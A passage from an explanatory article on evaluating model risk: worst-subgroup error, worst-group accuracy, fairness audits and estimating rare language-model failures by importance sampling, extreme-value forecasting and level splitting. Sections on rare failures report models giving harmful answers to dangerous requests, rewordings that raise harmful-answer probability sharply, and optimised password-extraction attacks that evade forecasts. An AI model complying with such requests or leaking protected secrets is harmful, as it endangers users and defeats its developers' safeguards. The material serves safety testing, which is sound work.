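Suppose the predicted error rate for the worst 20% of inputs is 19%, but the model errs on only 15% of them. The correction in step 3 is then −4 points, so the estimate is 15%. In effect, the procedure guards against the selection effect by using one sample to find the inputs that look worst and another to measure the model's errors.

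The correction can't recover high-loss inputs that the loss predictor missed. A predictor that ranked inputs at random would give an estimate near the overall error rate, even if the model did very badly on some subgroup. A low worst-case figure is therefore reassuring only if the predictor is good. The worst-case risk is also harder to estimate for small shares, because the guaranteed bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α. Li and colleagues compute the certificate from the predicted losses without the correction, so an evaluator should check the corrected risk at the certificate's share before relying on the certificate.

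### What the measure changed in model choice

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Earlier research found that a linear model predicts the dose as well on average as more complex models, but it might still do worse on unusual patients. Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression (a close variant) and two tree-based methods on 4,788 patients, using every recorded feature as an attribute.

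The linear model did about as well as the others even on the worst 5%, roughly the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over. A hospital could therefore keep the simpler model. But all four did badly on small subpopulations, with squared errors up to six times the average, so switching between them would not help those patients. Their doses may be hard to predict from the recorded features, so these large errors don't show that a better model is possible.

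In the second experiment, the measure did change the choice of model. Four models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use, with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images taken up to 2013. One was based on CLIP, the image-text model that Domino uses. The others were pretrained on ImageNet, which is much smaller than CLIP's training set. Li and colleagues estimated each model's worst-case risk on the older images, using attributes such as place, year and cloud cover, and then tested the models on images from 2016 to 2018.

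| Model | Average loss on older images | Later accuracy | Later accuracy in Africa | Later loss in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

Average loss would have favored the DenseNet trained for stability, which had the lowest accuracy on later images. The CLIP-based model had a much lower worst-case loss, and its advantage grew as the subset's share of the data shrank. It also had the highest accuracy on the later images.

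This is one choice among four models, and earlier work had already shown that CLIP did well on this dataset, so the choice was not a blind prediction. Confidence probably explains part of the result too. In Africa, the CLIP-based model was only 5 points more accurate than the standard DenseNet, but its loss was over 40% lower. That loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the measure may have detected overconfidence as much as inaccuracy.

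### The choice of attributes and share

If the attributes can't tell the group with a 22% error rate from one of the 2% groups, the two look like one group with a 12% error rate, and the error rate on the worst 10% of inputs appears to be 12% instead of 22%. More detailed attributes can only raise the true worst case, but they make it harder to estimate. With the satellite images, adding the true type of land use to the attributes made the worst case much worse for all the models. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same attributes and the same share of inputs.

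If the minimum share is large, the measurement can miss a small subset where errors have serious consequences. For example, if a model gets 80% of inputs wrong in a subset that makes up 1% of the data and 5% wrong everywhere else, the worst 10% of the data has an error rate of only 12.5%. Evaluators who can't decide on one minimum share can average the risk over several, an extension Li and colleagues also describe.

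Another problem with a small share is that the worst subpopulation may never occur in practice. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a related method that lets the user hold the distribution of some variables fixed, though Li and colleagues argue that its estimator lacks the claimed correction. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show that fixing variables may not be enough. Their simulated model predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. With the proportion of sick patients held fixed, the worst 20% consists of healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not. The data contain enough of both to make up that 20%, but no hospital would test patients that way.

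Thams and colleagues prefer to have experts specify which practices might change and by how much, then search for the worst case within those limits. They consider the two approaches complementary, which seems right. The worst 20% is absurd as a forecast of a new hospital's patients, but it includes real sick patients who went untested, and a doctor would want to know that the model performs poorly on them.

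### Putting costs into the loss

So far, every error in the ten groups has counted as 1. If one of the groups with a 2% error rate consists of questions about drug doses, and an error there does as much harm as 20 ordinary errors, its conditional risk becomes 40 per 100 inputs.

| Minimum share | Worst case, errors per 100 inputs | Worst case, cost per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 40 |
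| 20% | 15.5 | 31 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 9.8 |

The worst tenth is now the dose group, even though errors there are as rare as anywhere in the data. This holds for any severity weight above 11. If the limit is a loss of 10 per 100 inputs, the certificate rises from 43% to 97.5%, so the model meets the limit on average over all the data, but the worst subset exceeds it at almost any smaller size. Heavy severity weights also make the estimate noisier.

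*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the 11, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on four kinds of harm, such as bias. The loss is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four grades h, so a single grade of 0.9 adds more to it than three grades of 0.5. The main measure is each model's average loss on its worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

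The main table in Abhishek and colleagues' paper doesn't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal averages (0.46 and 0.45), and their tail losses differed by only 8% (3.50 and 3.78). Ranking all 11 models by the tail instead of the average only swaps those two. The tail also consists of individual answers, so it could partly reflect unusually harsh grades. In this case, the average would have worked almost as well for choosing a model.

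### Worst-group accuracy over named groups

A simpler measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever of several named groups it handles worst. In the ten-group example, it is 78%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, preferred named groups because a search over all possible shifts can end in an implausible one. They showed how far the average can be from the worst group under standard training:

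| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Tell blond from dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up less than 1% of the training data. A worst-case figure computed over subsets of at least 10% of the data would dilute their errors by averaging them with results on other examples. Worst-group accuracy would show those errors in full, but only if someone had named the group.

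Evaluators can also use a measure between average accuracy across groups and accuracy on the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) starts with equally weighted groups, lets the weights shift by a limited amount, and reports the lowest resulting accuracy. For a standard model on CelebA, accuracy was 81% with equal weights, fell from 74% to 58% as the allowed shift grew, and was 45% on the worst group alone.

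Larger models have not eliminated these gaps. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that large vision-language models, used without extra training, often had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA than a standard image model. Larger versions were more accurate on average, but the gaps between groups sometimes widened.

Developers may know which group a model performs worst on without knowing how to improve its performance there. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 86% on Waterbirds and 88% on CelebA by minimising the worst group's loss and stopping training early. But *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods rarely beat standard training for any group of hospital patients, and suggests collecting more data or less noisy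 data instead.

### The lowest of several noisy numbers

Worst-group accuracy is prone to the selection effect because it is the lowest of several measured accuracies. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined claims that a better prompt improves a language model's accuracy on its worst group. On a test of toxic-comment detection with eight identity groups, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group balanced accuracy by 1.9 points. If all 36 prompts were equally good, the best would show an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

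Worst-group accuracy can also understate progress. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points in Amharic, the worst language at the start. The worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points, because German then became the lowest. Marchenko and Somov recommend tracking the group that was worst at the start. They also use the average over the worst quarter of groups, which is less noisy than the minimum.

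### How many groups can an audit cover?

Tail averages also need less data when there are very many groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, studied how many samples an auditor needs to tell a model that treats all groups alike from one with a gap of at least ε. Here a gap is the difference between a group's result and the average. For the largest gap in any group, the number is proportional to

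number of groups / ε²

so each additional yes/no attribute doubles it. For the average gap over a fixed share of the worst groups, the number grows only with the square root of the number of groups.

The test needs fewer people because it estimates how much results vary between groups, rather than each group's result separately. This variance is useful because a large average gap in the tail makes it large, and it can be estimated from pairs of people in the same group. Even with a million equal groups, a random sample of about 1,400 people will contain one such pair on average. The test needs many pairs, but an auditor who can choose whom to sample can draw two people from each of a limited number of groups, so the required sample doesn't depend on the total number of groups.

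Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate that 50,000 samples are enough to test for a gap of 10 points across at most about 200,000 groups when the measure is the largest gap, or 39 million when it is the average over the worst 10%. These theoretical limits allow the test to be wrong 45% of the time, barely better than chance, so a useful audit would cover far fewer groups.

The tail test gives a weaker guarantee, however. It did much better than the usual test in their simulations with 1,024 groups, but a fifth of those groups had a large gap. If only one of 1,024 equal-sized groups had a gap of 45 points and the others had none, the average over the worst 10% would be less than half a point. The test also doesn't identify the affected groups. Auditors can weight groups by importance instead of size, which would give a rare group with grave errors a larger share of the tail, but they would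 first have to know which group that is.

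## How is failure measured where it is too rare to see by sampling?

An evaluator may know which inputs matter and still never see the model fail on them, because the failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A test without failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. This is the bound used in the hard gates for financial documents.

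After 60 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 5%, because a model that fails on one case in 20 would pass all 60 about 4.6% of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from endoscopic operations. The rule works well for n above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no trial participant had, including within age and gender subgroups. The same source warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If a company tests a drug on 300 people, the limit is 1% for every side effect that none of them had, however implausible. This limit is the highest rate that the test can't exclude, not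 an estimate of the true rate.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100.

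A language model's failures can be rare for two reasons. A rare query may cause a failure nearly every time, or a common query may cause one only occasionally, because the model's output is partly random. Some methods for estimating rare failures measure only one of these two kinds of failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if not. Then

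failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The evaluator draws n inputs from q, gives each failure the weight p(x) / q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n.

Suppose one message in 1,000 to a pharmacy chatbot is about a child's dose, and the chatbot errs on 10% of these messages and on no others. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, and a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no errors. If the evaluator makes half of the sample messages about children's doses, about 50 of the 1,000 answers will be wrong. Each error gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. This estimate will typically be off by about 14%, and a random sample would need about 526,000 messages to be as precise.

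A poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the chatbot also errs on 10% of messages about pregnancy, which make up another one in 1,000 messages, so the true failure rate is 0.0002. The evaluator doesn't suspect this, so only one test message in 100,000 is about pregnancy. In about 999 of every 1,000 such tests, no pregnancy error turns up, and the estimate is around 0.0001, half the true rate. In the remaining test, one pregnancy error gets a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is 500 times too high. The estimate is right when averaged over many tests, but almost every test is wrong, and the typical one looks precise because it contains 50 errors with equal weights.

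Drawing a tenth of the test messages from ordinary use would prevent any weight from exceeding 10. That rules out the wild overestimates, but a test of 1,000 messages would still miss the pregnancy errors about 99% of the time. If q leaves out pregnancy altogether, even the average over many tests is wrong.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied importance sampling to whole texts. They studied a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They multiplied the probability of each text by

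e^(−λ × φ)

where φ is the text's readability score, which is higher for harder texts, and λ sets how strongly the sampling favours one end of the scale. With λ = −0.5, a text that scores ten points higher than another gains a factor of about 148 over it. To draw from this distribution, a program keeps the beginning of a text, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its score. Dorman and colleagues chose a small model and a harmless property so that they could work through the whole method, and they leave its use on large commercial models to later work.

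Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling works by causing many failures during the test, which could itself be dangerous.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures before any occur. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They use the highest probabilities in a test to estimate how much higher the probability could go among many more queries.

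The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme-value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample) implies that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

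ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

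| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Many small risks can also add up. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. For a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, that chance is 63%.

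To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models' base versions, all from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

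The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which assumes the scores are normally distributed, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. A developer would usually prefer the extreme-value method, because a forecast that is too low can make a model look safe to release.

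Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% were right about whether its elicitation probability would exceed one half. None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later queries.

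### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in all of them the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one case, chosen because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

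They trace such errors to three causes. First, chance affects the few scores that determine the line, which tends to make forecasts too high with the usual settings. Second, the true relationship may be curved, which can make a forecast too high or too low. Third, the test may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in real use, which always lowers the forecast. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains no such attacks, the line describes only ordinary prompts, however carefully it is fitted.

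This may also explain why the two studies differ. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance with the same instruction, so a small sample probably resembled the rest, whereas real users write far more varied prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell. But when they removed the safeguard against making the model riskier and always tested on the same prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A developer who trains for predictability therefore has to measure safety as well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2.

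### One answer or 10,000

Forecasts of this kind depend on good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and getting these by counting harmful answers requires many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method samples answers from a variant of the model that is more prone to harmful output, then weights each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the variant. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

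They first showed how much a single answer can miss by giving five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around safety training. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. The single answer is the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word.

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
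| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks almost as safe as Olmo-3-7B when each request is answered once, but clearly less safe when each is answered 10,000 times. The order of the models can also change. Angell and colleagues report that the larger Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

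An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and rare-event estimates are very sensitive to its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of perfectly safe requests will have at least one flag after 10,000 answers. The false-alarm rate can't have been that high for every model here, because Olmo's figure would then be at least 63%, but the judge could have made more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. False alarms also set a floor for importance-sampling estimates, which include every answer the judge flags. People can check the flagged answers because there are few of them, but harmful answers that the judge missed would be much harder to find.

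The lowest estimates also lack a good check. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, but they left out requests with no harmful answers, which were about 82% of the requests for Olmo. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, whereas by the 3/n rule, 10,000 harmless answers show only that the probability is below about three in 10,000.

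An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to how the model handles the question, because rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Grok-3, another language model, wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even if the other 24 rewordings were perfectly safe, a user who picked one of the 25 at random would have a more than 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, over 80,000 times the estimate for the original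 wording.

Estimates for many queries are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of queries are below the limit, a set of 1,000 new ones has a 63% chance of containing at least one above it. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict these chances for the other 70%, and predicted them well. They seem to have split the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every question would have rewordings in both parts, and the test would show less about entirely new questions.

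The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

### Probabilities down to one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the other kind of rarity, in which the model always gives the same output for a given input but few inputs lead to an unwanted output. They ran very small language models, with one to four layers, on random sequences such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. They wanted to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Because the models were so small, the researchers could run each on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one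 in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the model produce a rare token. Another extrapolates from the model's activations without finding any such input. It splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate of the token's probability is the share of these that would produce it. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, but the procedure only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

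Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton explain why a search for inputs can't always work. Suppose a model calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶. Similarly, a model could have a failure that no search can trigger but that an analysis of its activations might still measure.

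Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models and split each rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method scores an activation by how far the target token is ahead of the best other token, or behind it. The event occurs when the score reaches zero. For rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

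The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a population of points that represent ordinary activations, and score them.
2. Set a level that only some of the points reach. Record their share, discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move each copy by small random steps that keep it close to typical activations, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

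If one point in ten reaches each new level, nine levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 independent points per level, the estimate would typically be off by about 28%, whereas 9,000 random inputs would almost certainly include no failures. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

The search uses activations because they can change in arbitrarily small steps, while text has to change by at least one token. But the search may reach activations that no real text produces. The result also depends on the probability distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to ordinary activations, and they attribute some severe underestimates to a poor fit in its tails.

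*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) adapted the idea to models whose activations are hidden, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method moves through lists of random numbers, turns them into prompts using a separate open model's vocabulary, and raises the level according to the response. With as few as 200 prompts, it could estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. But the estimates varied substantially with the open model that supplied the vocabulary, so the paper treats them as a common measure for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

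### How much worse is an underestimate?

An estimate that is ten times too low may let a dangerous model through, while one that is ten times too high may delay a safe one. To compare estimation methods, someone has to decide how these errors compare. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate:

loss = p / p̂ − ln(p / p̂) − 1

The loss is 6.70 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.40 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in a real evaluation. Parulekar and Liu found that without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

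Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable setting, α:

loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Ignoring ε, the losses for errors by a factor of ten are:

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

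At α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss.

The choice of α can change which method is better. Suppose method A is always ten times too high, and method B is five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half. B has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (1.37 against 2.96), but A has the lower average loss at α = 2 (1.40 against 1.60). The same reversal occurred in the experiments. At α = 1.5, splitting into levels beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombining activations was better on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

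When an evaluator is unsure of the true probability, the symmetric setting, α = 1.5, rewards reporting less than the expected failure rate. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The expected failure rate is then about one in 200,000, but the estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in 10 million, because the factor p^(α − 2) gives more weight to the case where the probability is low. Scores that weight storm days more heavily also reward distorted reports, because their weights depend on the truth too. The factor disappears at α = 2, so that setting is safer for anyone who wants to know how many failures to expect.

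The values treated as true in these experiments are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the value measured for it is typically off by about 48%. It is also unclear whether any of these rankings would hold for large models, natural prompts or failures that develop over a whole conversation.

### When use changes after release

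Every estimate of a rare failure applies to a particular distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI simulates realistic conversations to estimate how often unwanted behaviour occurs, but that these estimates are less precise when the behaviour is very rare. Level splitting can measure much rarer events, but so far it has been used on inputs that are less like real use.

The inputs a model receives in real use can also change. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested the password game on only the mildest type of attack and then used the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the inputs that random sampling almost never finds. Even a failure rate of one in a billion gives little protection if someone can search for the failing input and share it.

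Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. The highest probability so far would show how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour. New forecasts would also cover a shorter period, so the way people use the model would have less time to change.

When an evaluator already knows which subset of inputs is high-consequence, they can measure the failure rate within it separately from its share of use. If the pharmacy chatbot answers 3,000 random questions about children's doses without an error, its error rate on them is probably below 0.1%. If one message in 1,000 is on that topic, such errors affect at most about one message in a million overall. Establishing the same limit by testing random messages would have taken 3 million answers without an error. If a children's hospital then adopts the chatbot and the share rises to 20%, the limit becomes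 one in 5,000. The evaluator can calculate this without a new test, provided the hospital's questions about doses resemble those in the original test.
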